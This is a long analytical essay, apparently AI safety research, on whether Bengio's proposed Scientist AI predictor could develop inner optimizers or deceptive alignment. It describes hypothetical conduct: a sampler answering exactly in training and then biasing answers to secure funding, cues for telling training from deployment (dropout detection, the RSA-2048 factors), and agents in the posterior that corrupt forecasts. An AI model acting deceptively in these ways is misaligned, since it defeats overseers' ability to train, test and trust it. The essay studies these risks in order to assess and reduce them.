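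But the designers expect a single pass through the network to be incoherent at times and easy to fool, so the 2025 plan adds run-time deliberation, in which the system generates explanations, arguments and proofs before it gives a probability. The paper compares this to the tree search in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. It suggests training the deliberation with a GFlowNet objective that favors short explanations that reduce uncertainty, and notes that changing the network's "temperature" can turn it into an approximate optimizer. Lowering the temperature exaggerates the differences between scores. In the four-theory example, raising every score to the fourth power gives 1, 16, 1 and 256, so the sampler would write 11 about 93% of the time instead of 50%.

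A system that deliberates in this way searches by design, with mixed effects on its networks. Hubinger and colleagues argue that building a search into a system makes it less useful for the system's learned parts to develop their own. In the 2026 design, ordinary code averages over the intermediate statements, which should leave less of that work to the Predictor. But training also produces the Explainer, which has to find the few statements worth averaging over, and a search would be useful for that.

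Memory makes inner optimizers more likely because it lets a network save partial results and continue a long calculation. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes an elaborate search less likely. Within a single query, a network could still save some partial results, because the Explainer's statements can serve as notes, and a sampler that writes a theory bit by bit reads its own earlier bits.

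Finally, gradient descent must be able to reach the optimizer by small steps, most of which reduce the loss. Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of a search algorithm may need to be in place before it improves performance. This may be less of an obstacle for a sampler than for a network that plays long games, because even a crude comparison of two explanations could improve a forecast. Experiments on planning inside trained networks are a better guide than theory to whether gradient descent can reach an optimizer.

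### What an inner optimizer might optimize

A network that searches for high-scoring theories is not necessarily dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues worry about the case where its internal objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and training rewards the light. An optimizer that values the light and one that values button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so training cannot select between them based on their behavior.

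A sampler could acquire a substitute objective of this kind. For example, it might rank theories by how readily a competent scientist would accept them. That ranking might closely match the true score where scientists have already done good work, but it would go wrong where experts share a mistake. Limits on computation make an inner optimizer less likely to arise, but they make one that does arise more likely to have a substitute objective. Hubinger and colleagues explain this with evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain has a reason to avoid stubbing its toe without doing that calculation.

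Unlike people who train networks on human answers, the designers can generate and score unlimited new theories, so they can look for cases where the substitute and the true score differ. This advantage is limited because the likelihood of the data under a complicated theory takes too much computation to calculate. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the likelihood with the inference machine, so a bias in that network could affect both its answers and the scores that are supposed to correct them.

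A substitute for the score is still a way of ranking theories, and the argument so far gives no strong reason to expect it to become a preference about the outside world. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that this change happens, and their most serious scenario begins after it has.

### The conditions for deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is the hypothesized case in which a network with its own goal performs well in training in order to keep that goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that crosses a small grid five times. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over all five runs. Training updates the agent only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B in either of them, the update replaces its objective with A, and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A both times, it keeps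 its objective and can reach B in the remaining three runs. An agent that knew all this would do best by going to A until the updates stopped.

An equivalent sampler would give theory 11 its correct probability of 0.5 during training, then inflate it to 0.6 afterwards to secure the laboratory's funding. Because its answers in training are exact, the loss is zero and gradient descent has nothing to correct. Hubinger and colleagues say that the hidden objective "crystallizes" at this stage. The hidden objective no longer affects the outputs that training scores, so training has little influence over it.

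They give three conditions for this to happen:

1. The network has an objective that extends across updates to its weights.
2. It can model the fact that training selects it for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does.

Of these conditions, a stateless sampler trained on fixed data is least likely to meet the first, having an objective that extends beyond one episode. Hubinger and colleagues think such an objective is most plausible when training requires it, for example when an action in one episode permanently affects later ones. The Predictor's answer to one query does not change the next query or the data, so it gains nothing by planning ahead.

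But the weights could still hold such an objective. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that the agent only has to care about what its successors will do, and does not have to think of itself as one continuing individual. A preference that the laboratory get its funding would meet this requirement even if it didn't refer to updates, because later versions of the network will also influence the funding. Statelessness and fixed data remove the most obvious pressure toward a long-lasting objective, but they do not make one impossible.

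The 2025 design also links one stage of training to the next. The inference machine helps score theories, the world model learns from the scores, and the world model then generates examples that the inference machine trains on. An inference machine with its own objective could use this loop to influence its later training, although the loss would not reward it for doing so.

The second condition is easier to meet. Hubinger and colleagues describe a network that forecasts technology stocks and learns from its data how people build AI systems, including systems like itself. A Predictor trained on a broad library could learn the same thing. The 2025 paper describes the Scientist AI as having no built-in situational awareness, but the 2026 design requires the Predictor to estimate what would happen if the system gave a particular answer. The Predictor must therefore represent the system's outputs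 and their effects, though it could do so without representing that it is that system. The loss does not require it to make that connection, but a capable network would have most of the information needed to make it.

As for the third condition, a network that knew about training would probably also know that training eventually ends. To act on this, it would need to recognize when training had ended, or at least guess.

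### Whether a network can tell that it is being trained

Statelessness helps the designers because a deceptive Predictor, with no memory of earlier queries, could look for evidence of deployment only in the current one. But some queries would provide that evidence. Once deployed, the Predictor will receive questions about events that happened after its data ended, and a guardrail will receive real proposals from other AIs. Hubinger and colleagues mention a subtler clue, the factors of a 617-digit number called RSA-2048, which nobody could include in the training data today but someone may eventually compute.

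There may also be signs of training outside the query. Engineers train some networks with dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal values to zero so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. They switch it off after training, so if a network could detect dropout, it would have evidence that it was being trained.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight openly available language models could detect disturbances to their internal values. They showed each model two sentences, applied dropout or added random noise to its internal values while it processed one of them, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. The models could still answer simple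 questions about the content of the sentences, so they were not just choosing the disturbed sentence whatever they were asked.

Naming the disturbance was much harder for the models. Without examples, only two of the eight, both Qwen models, got steadily better at telling dropout from noise as the disturbance grew stronger. One of them, Qwen3-32B, strongly tended to answer "dropout" and correctly named the strongest noise only 14.5% of the time. When the researchers offered the words "masking" and "jitter" instead, it identified noise correctly up to 86.7% of the time.

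These results show that a network can have access to a possible sign of training, but not that any network uses it. The researchers asked the models directly about the disturbance and did not test whether dropout changed their answers to other questions. According to the models' technical reports, none had trained with either disturbance, so they had no chance to learn to associate dropout with training. Fornasiere and colleagues leave open whether such training would strengthen the ability. Designers could train a Predictor without dropout, as many recent language models are, but they would still have to deal with differences between training and deployment queries. Fornasiere and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its recent models can distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs.

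A network might not even need to know which run it is in. If the agent on the grid can't tell which of the five it is in, its best strategy is to choose at random, going to B somewhat more than half the time. This strategy would work much worse for a Predictor that faces millions of training queries, because frequent errors would raise its loss and gradient descent would correct them. It would do better to wait for rare queries on which a biased answer would be especially valuable. How many such queries training fails to cover is part of a broader question about what behavior a small loss doesn't rule out.

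A tight limit on computation should also favor an honest network over a deceptive one, because a deceptive network has to look for opportunities to pursue its own goal as well as do its task. Hubinger and colleagues accept this but suspect that on a hard task, the extra work might be small compared with the task itself.

### Criticisms of the Scientist AI

Some critics of the Scientist AI think that selecting networks for accuracy could produce an agent, even if the designers don't intend it. One version of the argument, which Bengio and colleagues discuss in 2026, is that any persistent goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. This would include the goal of predicting accurately, since a system could improve its predictions by gathering more computing power or by making the world simpler. The designers' reply is consequence invariance, which is a good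 answer to the claim that training would reward such behavior. It is a weaker answer to the possibility that the network acquires a general preference for accuracy. The fixed data would satisfy that preference during training, but the preference could extend to other predictions afterwards.

Another criticism is that the three pillars of agency (intelligence, affordances and goals) may not be independent. A system built without goals might still tend to develop them if it is intelligent enough and has even a narrow way to act. Bengio and colleagues restrict both goals and affordances partly so that one safeguard remains if the other fails, and they accept in their 2025 paper that agency could emerge in several subtle ways.

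Critics have also suggested that a system without memory could store information for itself in the outside world, because its answers influence what people do and write, and some of this may enter the training data for its next version. The designers reply that the current training run does not reward attempts to manipulate future data. But an inner optimizer that already had a goal involving its successors would not need that reward, so the reply holds only if the network has not acquired such a goal in some other way.

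The short-term version of the plan is more exposed to all of these worries. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed building the first guardrails by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, and acknowledged that this gives weaker assurances than training from scratch. Such a model has already learned to imitate people and, in most cases, to earn rewards. If it already contains an inner optimizer, posterior training might not remove it. The Predictor analysed in the 2026 paper does not start from a pretrained language model, though the paper allows for experiments that start from one.

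The designers' most general defence is that large-scale harm requires coordinated errors, which are too rare for an optimizer to find reliably without a signal of how close it is. The Predictor's training does not provide that signal, but an inner optimizer could generate its own. The Predictor has to forecast the effects of its answers, so it could estimate how much each possible answer would advance some outcome. It would then need only a disposition to use these estimates when choosing what to report. One objective stored in the weights could coordinate errors across thousands of queries, without gradient descent having to find each error separately.

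The designers intend their bound on dangerous Predictors to cover this case too. How much the bound helps depends on how training changes the odds of getting a dangerous Predictor, since networks that are rare among random weights may be more common among those that predict well.

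## The view that the network may search and model agents without wanting anything

The 2019 account of inner optimizers and the designers' case for the Scientist AI could both be partly right. Training might produce a network that searches but has no preferences about the world. On this intermediate view, the danger of an internal search depends on the criterion it uses to rank options. If it ranks theories only by how well they explain the data, it is doing what the loss trains it to do, and a more powerful search would only do that better.

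Suppose two theories are equally long and explain the data equally well, but a laboratory would respond to one of them by buying the network a larger computer. A search that ranks theories by fit would rank them equally, even if the network has a detailed model of the laboratory and can predict the purchase, because the prediction doesn't affect the ranking. For the network to have a goal about the world, its forecast of what its answer will cause would also have to influence which answer it chooses.

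Bengio and colleagues maintain that one can model agents scientifically without being an agent. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a network may have to work out which moves would win. The network attributes the resulting plan to the player and uses it only to estimate what she will do. But a network that wanted to win could use the same computation to choose its own move. Anyone who holds the intermediate view therefore has to explain why training would make the network use this computation only for prediction.

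### Why a network might adopt a prediction objective faithfully

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make the most developed argument for this view in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They discuss language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, and accept that any competent predictor will be an inner optimizer in some capacity. A network predicting what will appear on a web forum tomorrow can't simulate the whole world, so it has to select which parts to use its limited computation on. They think training may still give such an optimizer the right objective, because the objective is so simple.

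Their measure of simplicity is the amount of information needed to specify an objective to a network that already has a good model of the world. Both an honest network and a deceptive one need the world model to predict well, so the comparison leaves it out. The objective of satisfying human preferences takes a lot of information to specify, because preferences are complicated and even a pointer to the right part of the world model could take many bits. A deceptively aligned network with a very simple long-term goal would not need that information in its objective, because it could work out during training what its trainers wanted to see. A training process biased toward simple networks might therefore favor the deceptive one.

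With prediction, there is very little left to specify once the network has its world model, so the deceptive network loses most of this advantage. The argument also covers training in which a network acquires rough substitute goals first and refines them later. Deception becomes attractive there if the network understands the training objective long before adopting it, and a simple objective leaves less time between the two. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predictors present the easiest version of the problem they know of, but they claim only that the prediction objective is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. That removes one reason to expect deception without settling which of two equally simple networks training would find.

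The comparison also depends on what Hubinger and colleagues call the network's "camera", the process that turns events in the world into training data. For a language model, the camera includes everything from people writing web pages to engineers filtering them. The network has to extend this process to new cases, such as text from a website that did not exist when training ended. Specifying the extension takes bits, and a deceptive network might save them by adopting whichever extension gave it the most power. But it would still have to specify its own goal well enough to recognize success in any possible world. Hubinger and colleagues expect the outcome to depend mainly on which of the two specifications is shorter, and suggest collecting data as simply as possible to help the honest network.

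The simplicity argument may be weaker for the Scientist AI's Predictor than for a language model. The Predictor's objective is the probability that a statement is true, and no record settles the truth of many statements it will face. Besides a model of the world and of how the data was collected, it needs a rule for when an ordinary sentence correctly describes that world. Contextualization, which labels each record as a fact or as something a source said, is supposed to teach this rule. The rule could still take many more bits to specify than "predict the next piece of text", and each extra bit weakens the argument.

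Hubinger and colleagues also share the 2019 worry that gradient descent could repurpose the machinery for predicting people's plans, and they consider this especially likely if reinforcement learning follows the predictive training. They think a predictor might come to treat the outside world as another computational resource, like its own attention. They doubt that behavioral tests could reliably distinguish such a predictor from one that doesn't treat the world this way.

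In the case from Hubinger and colleagues that is most awkward for the intermediate view, the network's objective doesn't change. A predictor facing a hard subproblem might search for an algorithm that solves it, and find and run one that has goals of its own. An agent with good values would have a reason to avoid running such an algorithm, but a network whose only objective is prediction would not. The researchers suggest moving more of the reasoning out of the network and into written steps that people or other systems can check, at least until the internal searches can be overseen.

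### Evidence that predicting and acting come apart

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, tested whether language models keep their ability to predict when developers train them to act. They compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Across nine collections of text, the RLHF versions had consistently higher perplexity than their base models, meaning that they gave less probability to the words that actually came next. This was true even on chat and instruction data, which resembled the material the RLHF versions had trained on.

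Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection. The RLHF versions still did not catch up, so the lost ability was not easy to restore. They leave open whether it survived somewhere in the weights.

They also found that the RLHF models concentrated their probability on fewer continuations. When reading its own output, an RLHF model gave the most likely next token (a word or part of one) an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models stayed well below 0.7. Across 80 prompts with 100 responses each, the most common ten-token sequence appeared on average in 60% of an RLHF model's responses to a prompt. Li and colleagues interpret these repeated passages as a kind of outline. A system that writes a long answer needs to anticipate what it will write later, so it benefits from making its own future predictable. A predictor, by contrast, has to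 preserve whatever uncertainty the world contains. In the four-theory example, a predictor writes 11 half the time, while a system that makes its own output predictable would always write it.

This is evidence that the two abilities can separate, since it shows that training for action can damage prediction. It does not show that a network that predicts well has no goals, because a base model could predict well and still have a goal that it rarely acted on. Li and colleagues studied only RLHF, on a few model families, and did not repeat the training from different random starts. They support their further claim, that a network of fixed size must always trade one ability against the other, only by argument. For a posterior sampler trained with a loss that penalizes the wrong spread, a goal that concentrated the network's probability in this way would raise the loss substantially, but a goal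 that altered only a handful of answers would barely raise it.

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) classifies systems by how well they simulate the effects of actions over time, and treats using the simulation to plan as a separate capability. A weather emulator can meet the paper's standard for a world model without containing a planner. To act well, a system also needs things like exploration, a specified reward and search. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) measures prediction and action choice in the same agents, at 710 decision points in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text. At each point, it fixes the action and compares the log probabilities the model gives to the true next observation and to a false one. It separately samples 64 responses to estimate which action the model would choose. Together, these measurements can show whether a model's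 choices change when its predictions about the effects of actions change.

Bengio now emphasizes the word "non-agentic" less. In an interview recorded in April 2026, 80,000 Hours podcast host Robert Wiblin compared the Scientist AI to a forecasting model that does not care what the weather is, and asked whether this indifference was central to the idea. Bengio replied that his way of communicating it "could have been better". He said he had concentrated on predictors without hidden goals while people were demanding agents. An honest predictor can help build an agent, because people can ask it how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and then choose actions based on its answers.

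This fits the intermediate view well. The network evaluates plans, and the user and the surrounding program supply the purpose. A predictor's lack of goals is therefore little evidence about whether the system someone builds around it has goals, and the designers' 2026 theorem does not cover that system. Bengio expects the same mathematics to yield guarantees for such an agent, but he told Wiblin that its predictor would be trained in a modified way. The modified training would need its own examination, since Hubinger and colleagues worry most about repurposed planning machinery when a predictor goes on to learn to act.

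### Why behavioral measures do not decide the matter

If a network's behavior revealed its goals, we could test a trained sampler for them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does.

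To apply the measure, one first picks a candidate utility function, which says how good each outcome would be. For every average utility that the system could attain, one finds the policy that attains it while being otherwise as random as possible. Together these policies represent pursuit of the goal at every level of competence. The score is the advantage of the best-fitting one over a uniform guess. For a single choice among *n* options,

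goal-directedness = max over *q* of the average of [ log *q*(choice) − log(1/*n*) ]

Here *q* ranges over those maximally random policies, and the average is over the choices the system makes. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse goes toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because the measure depends on how predictable the mouse is, not on whether it gets the cheese.

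The exact sampler for the four theories also has positive measured goal-directedness. If we treat its output as one choice among four and let the utility be the logarithm of a theory's score, the maximally random policies give each theory a probability proportional to its score raised to some power. With a power of 1, the policy is identical to the sampler, so the average log probability is minus the sampler's entropy, or −1.75 bits. A uniform guess gets −2 bits, so the sampler has 0.25 bits of goal-directedness toward the log-score, although it wants nothing in the world. A network that looked up three stored probabilities would get the same 0.25 bits as one that searched.

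Calling a sampler goal-directed therefore means little until one specifies what the goal is about. But specifying something in the world does not solve the problem. Suppose a laboratory funds whichever theory the sampler writes, and let the new utility be 1 if theory 11 gets the money and 0 otherwise.

| Sampler | Bits toward the log-score | Bits toward funding for 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 0 | 0 |
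| Exact posterior (11 has probability 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Biased to secure funding (11 has probability 0.6, others scaled down) | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Always writes 11 | 2 | 2 |

The exact sampler appears to pursue funding for theory 11 only because the evidence happens to favor that theory. The biased sampler really is pursuing the funding, but its choices fit the innocent objective slightly better than its actual one. Its higher funding score is evidence of this only to someone who already knows the correct posterior, and people who could calculate that posterior would not need the network.

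MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of goal-directedness depends on the choice of variables. With a flexible enough set of utilities, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so they see little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. A low score, meanwhile, may only mean that the system's goal involves a variable nobody measured. In one experiment, they enlarged the region that counted as the goal for an agent on a small grid. The optimal agent's score toward the official reward fell, because more policies could do well by accident. Its score toward the best-fitting utility stayed high, because the agent was heading for the nearest squares in the region.

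They also prove that a system scores zero toward anything its choices cannot affect. If the laboratory funded theories by lottery, both samplers would score zero toward funding, even if the biased one still had a disposition toward it in its weights. The test that keeps the data the same and varies what readers would do with the answer is more informative.

Even this test assumes that the network behaves the same way elsewhere. In an appendix to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues list behavioral signs of agency, such as how a model answers when asked whether it wants money or what it would do to avoid being shut down. They warn that the list cannot rule out deceptive alignment, because a deceptive network could give harmless answers. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a language model may say it wants money only because it is predicting a person who would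 say so. MacDermott and colleagues think reading a network's algorithm directly could be more robust than measuring its behavior, but in 2024 they judged the methods for doing so immature.

### Agents inside the hypotheses

A network without goals can still give answers that serve an agent's purposes if the posterior it is trained to sample from contains that agent. Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, argued in 2016 that the hypotheses in a simplicity-weighted posterior may contain scheming agents. If a hypothesis can be any program that generates the data, some short programs will describe the laws of a whole universe, and intelligent beings may arise in a few of those universes. These beings might want to influence whoever relies on the posterior. They could reproduce the data seen so far, which would give their program some posterior probability, and then make false predictions when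 it mattered.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a closely related problem under the name "anthropic capture". A predictor might give substantial probability to its data coming from a simulation. A future AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor's situation and altering what happens in them to change the predictor's predictions about the real world.

In the four-theory example, the probability of harm was 3/8, with 1/8 from theory 00 and 1/4 from theory 01. If an agent inside theory 01 made that theory forecast "harmless" for this one action, the correct Bayesian answer would fall to 1/8. A network that reported 1/8 would have zero loss and no goal of misleading anyone. More training would not help, because the network would already match its target.

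The designers reply that the prior favors honest theories over those with hidden agendas. The prior halves with each bit needed to describe a theory, so a theory that needs ten extra bits to describe an agenda starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the same theory without it. If the two fit the data equally well, that ratio stays the same. Because the network averages over theories, a theory with about a thousandth of the posterior can shift an answer by only about 0.001.

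The reply works for an agenda that someone has to add to an otherwise honest theory, but the margin is smaller than it looks. A hundred different ten-bit agendas that all pushed an answer the same way would together have about a tenth of the honest theory's weight. An unlikely premise can also outweigh the honest theory's thousandfold advantage over a theory with one such agenda. For example, a question might stipulate a particular string of random digits that has a probability of one in a million under the honest theory but is certain under the dishonest theory, because the simulators would produce it. Once the network assumes that premise, the dishonest theory is nearly a thousand times more probable than the honest one. The guardrail's policy of rejecting very improbable premises gives some protection against this.

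The reply does not work as it stands when the agent is a by-product of a short theory. The laws of physics do not mention human beings, yet human beings resulted from them. Similarly, a program that specifies the laws of some universe and where the data appear in it needs no extra bits to describe the schemers who evolve there. Suppose the honest theory needs 300 bits for the laws of our universe and 60 to locate our data. A rival might need 310 bits for its laws but only 40 to locate the data, because its inhabitants deliberately display them somewhere easy to describe. The rival is then ten bits shorter, so the factor of 1,024 favors it.

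The inhabitants must also guess whose data to imitate. If they display a million different data streams, the rival theory needs about 20 more bits to pick out ours, and the honest theory becomes the shorter one again, by ten bits. These lengths are invented and nobody can calculate the real ones, so we can't tell from a preference for short theories alone whether honest theories dominate the posterior.

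Limited computation gives the designers a better answer. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to underestimate the likelihood of theories whose predictions take a lot of computation to derive, which puts theories with unnecessary calculations at a great disadvantage. Few theories could need more computation than one that requires simulating a universe for long enough that its inhabitants begin to scheme. However, this protection depends on the network falling short of the exact posterior, so it would weaken as computing power grew, whereas the designers expect more computation to make their system safer.

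They could instead restrict what counts as a theory. The 2025 design favors causal models written in terms people can understand, each covering some aspect of the world. Such models leave much less room for a hidden universe than arbitrary programs do. Hubinger and colleagues would similarly like a predictor that considers only physical processes in the actual world as possible sources of its data. But they suspect that the simplest predictor considers every possible source, including simulations. If so, the bias toward simplicity that supports their argument about goals in the network also makes training less likely to produce the predictor they want.

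## What a small remaining training loss leaves undetermined

Suppose the posterior is a sound target, with no scheming agents among its probable theories. A network with zero trajectory balance loss on every path then samples from the posterior exactly. The network might search, and its readers' trust might be useful to it, but nothing inside it, including any preference about the world, could bias its answers. It would not choose which theory comes out on a given run either, because it supplies only the probabilities and the program around it draws the random numbers.

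A network with zero loss could still have goals, but this guarantee means they would not affect its answers. That would be enough for safety, except that training never brings a large network to zero loss on every path. If a goal does affect the answers, its effect must either be small enough to fit within the remaining loss or occur on queries that training did not score.

### How large an error a small average can hide

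Suppose a network is exact on every training query except one in a million, where its log-ratio is wrong by 5 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The flow on that query is then too small or too large by a factor of about 148 (e⁵). The loss there is 5² = 25, but the mean loss is only 0.000025. With this error, a guardrail could output a 0.07% risk of harm for an action whose true risk is 10%. A network that was wrong by half a percent on every query would have the same mean loss, so the mean alone could not distinguish the two.

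The mean does limit how common such errors are. If it is 0.000025, at most one training query in a million can be wrong by 5 nats or more, and the rate can be that high only if all the other queries are exact. But a guardrail that checked a billion similar actions could still make a thousand of these errors, and many more if the queries it gets wrong were more common in use than in training.

The calculation shows that a small loss permits such an error, not that training is likely to produce one. The squared loss works against large errors because its gradient grows in proportion to the error. Each time training draws the bad query, it pushes the answer toward the correct value a thousand times harder than if the answer were off by half a percent. A run with a billion queries would draw the bad query about a thousand times. The error is much more likely to survive on a query that training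 never draws, where the training loss does not limit it.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound that includes this dependence on the training samples. They measure the distance between the network's distribution and the target with a symmetric form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. For the sampler that wrote the four theories by flipping coins, it is 0.35. With trajectory balance,

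divergence ≤ *c* × √(2 × coverage × loss)

Here *c* is the total disagreement between the two distributions over paths, which is at most 2. The coverage is the largest ratio, across all paths, of a path's share of the disagreement to its share of the training samples, so a high number means poor coverage.

Hu and colleagues halve the squared logarithm, so the mean loss in the example becomes 0.0000125. If no path's share of the disagreement is more than twice its share of the samples, the divergence is at most 0.014. If half the disagreement lies on a path that appears once in a million training samples, the coverage is 500,000 and the limit rises to 7.1, which guarantees almost nothing. For the collapsed sampler, which produces only theory 01 and trains only on its own samples, the coverage is infinite. Nobody can calculate the coverage for a realistic run, because that would require knowing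 where the network is wrong.

Hu and colleagues also point out that some changes to the weights barely affect the training samples but may still change what the network does elsewhere. Gradient descent would not correct a preference or a harmless quirk that the network had acquired through such changes, so the mathematics is consistent with both.

### How trained samplers miss their targets

A sampler can train on most of a space and still get the distribution wrong. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a network that built sets by adding items one at a time, where each item contributed a fixed amount to the logarithm of the set's score. The network trained only on sets that lacked item 1. With 32 items and sets of three, such sets make up about 91% of the space. The network still failed to learn the distribution, because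 its training data contained no information about how much item 1 contributed to the score. A network that trained on its own samples, mixed with some random choices, did learn it.

The gaps in the training mattered more than its breadth. A Predictor's training could similarly be very broad and still omit one kind of question, such as questions about actions nobody has tried yet.

Training on the network's own samples has a different weakness, because the network rarely writes the theories it underestimates. Suppose a theory with a posterior probability of 10% gets 1/148 of the flow it should, and the estimate of Z has settled at a value that makes every other path exact. The network then writes that theory about once in 1,300 attempts instead of once in ten, so its mean loss is only about 0.02, even though the loss on that theory is 25. Mixing in random choices helps, but *Avoid What You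 Know* (2026) illustrates how a sampler trained this way may keep drawing from a region it already approximates well while misrepresenting other probable regions.

In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024) examined these problems in a space small enough to check completely. They used all 72,296 graphs of up to seven nodes in two colors and scored them in three ways, which ranged from counting colors to finding tightly connected groups of one color. To test generalization, they hid a tenth of the graphs, choosing large ones and everything the sampler could build from them. Networks that learned directly from the exact step probabilities generalized well to the hidden graphs. Some matched the target better than GFlowNets that were allowed to explore the whole space.

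GFlowNets did worse when trained on paths from a fixed collection of graphs instead of their own samples. On the harder tasks, some of these networks failed badly to match the target, even when no graphs were hidden from them. But multiplying a network's flow into a graph by its probability of stopping there gives an implied score for that graph, and these scores were still reasonable, even for graphs the network had never seen. In two simpler settings, sequences and grids, networks trained the same way matched the target adequately.

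This makes it harder to find a goal by looking inside a network. These GFlowNets contained fairly good information about the scores but sampled from the wrong distribution, and the choice of training data is enough to explain the mismatch. So if a Predictor's internal values supported a better answer than the one it gave, researchers could not conclude from that alone that a goal had distorted the answer.

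Some errors come from limits on what a network can compute. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler that started with a graph of eight nodes, each with three neighbors, and had two ways to add an edge. The resulting graphs had scores of 0.1 and 0.9. A common type of graph network cannot distinguish the two choices, because it computes the same representation for every node in such a graph, so the sampler chose each half the time throughout training. With trajectory balance, the best it could do would be to set Z to 0.6 and assign 0.3 to each graph. That is three times the first graph's score and a third of the second's, which gives a loss of 1.2 on each path. When the researchers let the network take the resulting graphs into account before choosing, it learned the right probabilities.

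An error of this kind persists however long training lasts, but it doesn't depend on how anyone would use the graphs. An error that served a goal would depend on the consequences of the answer, and it could occur even where the network was able to distinguish the options. In practice, the two may look alike. For example, a network of limited capacity may give unusual cases estimates that are too close to the average, and so underestimate the risk of unusually dangerous actions. Its errors on the most important queries would then all be in the same direction, as they would if the network had the goal of getting those actions to go ahead.

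The effect of an error also depends on where in the construction it occurs. In the four-theory example, suppose the sampler sends one extra unit of flow toward the names that begin with 0. The total rises from eight units to nine, and the probability of harm rises from 3/8 to 4/9. According to bounds that da Silva and colleagues derive, this mistake moves between 6.9% and 9.7% of the total probability, depending on how the later steps divide the extra unit. A bias in one early choice could therefore shift a sampler's answers to many questions, whether the bias comes from a goal or from learning that choice badly.

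### More computation and wider safety margins

Bengio and colleagues propose to shrink the gap with more computation and to allow for the rest by estimating the error and making the guardrail cautious. Results from Hu and colleagues support the first part of this plan if training covers all paths well and the loss is smooth enough. Under those conditions, their bound on the divergence falls with the square root of the number of training steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The bound stops falling at a floor that depends on which corrections the network can make through small changes to its weights. A larger network may lower the floor, but extra steps do not help with questions of a kind that training omits.

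The posterior over detailed scientific theories is also a hard target. da Silva and colleagues, in the paper with the set-building example, find that guarantees of generalization weaken as construction paths get longer and as the target becomes more sharply peaked. A detailed theory takes many steps to write, and a lot of data can concentrate the posterior on a few theories. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) derives that the number of samples required grows in proportion to the mismatch between the training distribution and the target, although Hu and colleagues note that its losses differ from the usual squared logarithm. Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024), in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, designed experiments on objects with longer construction paths than any in training.

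The designers can choose which questions to train on, and this may help more than a longer run. If they drew the troublesome question once in a thousand times instead of once in a million, the same error would add 0.025 to the mean loss instead of 0.000025, and training would correct it a thousand times as often. But they have to know which questions are likely to be troublesome. Questions about obvious dangers are easy to include, but the network could also be biased on a question whose importance nobody recognized.

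Confidence intervals are less useful against rare errors. With a mean loss of 0.000025, the typical error is about half a percent, so an interval of twice that size would extend 1% on either side of the estimate. The estimate for the bad query is off by a thousand times the typical error. To allow for an error that large, a guardrail meant to block actions with more than a 1% risk would have to block every action with a reported risk above 0.007%, including many harmless ones.

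Statistical guarantees for trained samplers have the same limitation. Da Silva and colleagues obtained the first informative ones for GFlowNets, on four small tasks. They used 30,000 construction paths for each task and set aside 40% to calculate the guarantee. The guarantee limits only the average error on new paths from the same distribution, not the largest error or the average error on queries that someone selects because a wrong answer would be useful.

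### What a wrongly generalized goal would be for a sampler

In the best-known example of training failing to determine a goal, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in 2022 to reach a coin in a computer game. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still jumping over the obstacles skilfully. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals.

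Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define this failure, which they call goal misgeneralization, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Under their definition, the system performs optimally by the training objective on all the training distributions, but on new ones it performs optimally by some other objective and very badly by the original. This excludes a system that merely becomes incompetent in unfamiliar situations, as the graph sampler did when it could not distinguish its options.

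A sampler could fail in this way by answering a different question, such as whether experts would accept a claim rather than whether it is true. It might also repeat a habit from training. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* notes that a network that has learned to favor certain steps may favor them again in similar new situations where they are wrong. This counts as goal misgeneralization, rather than an ordinary error, only if the habit consistently serves some other objective.

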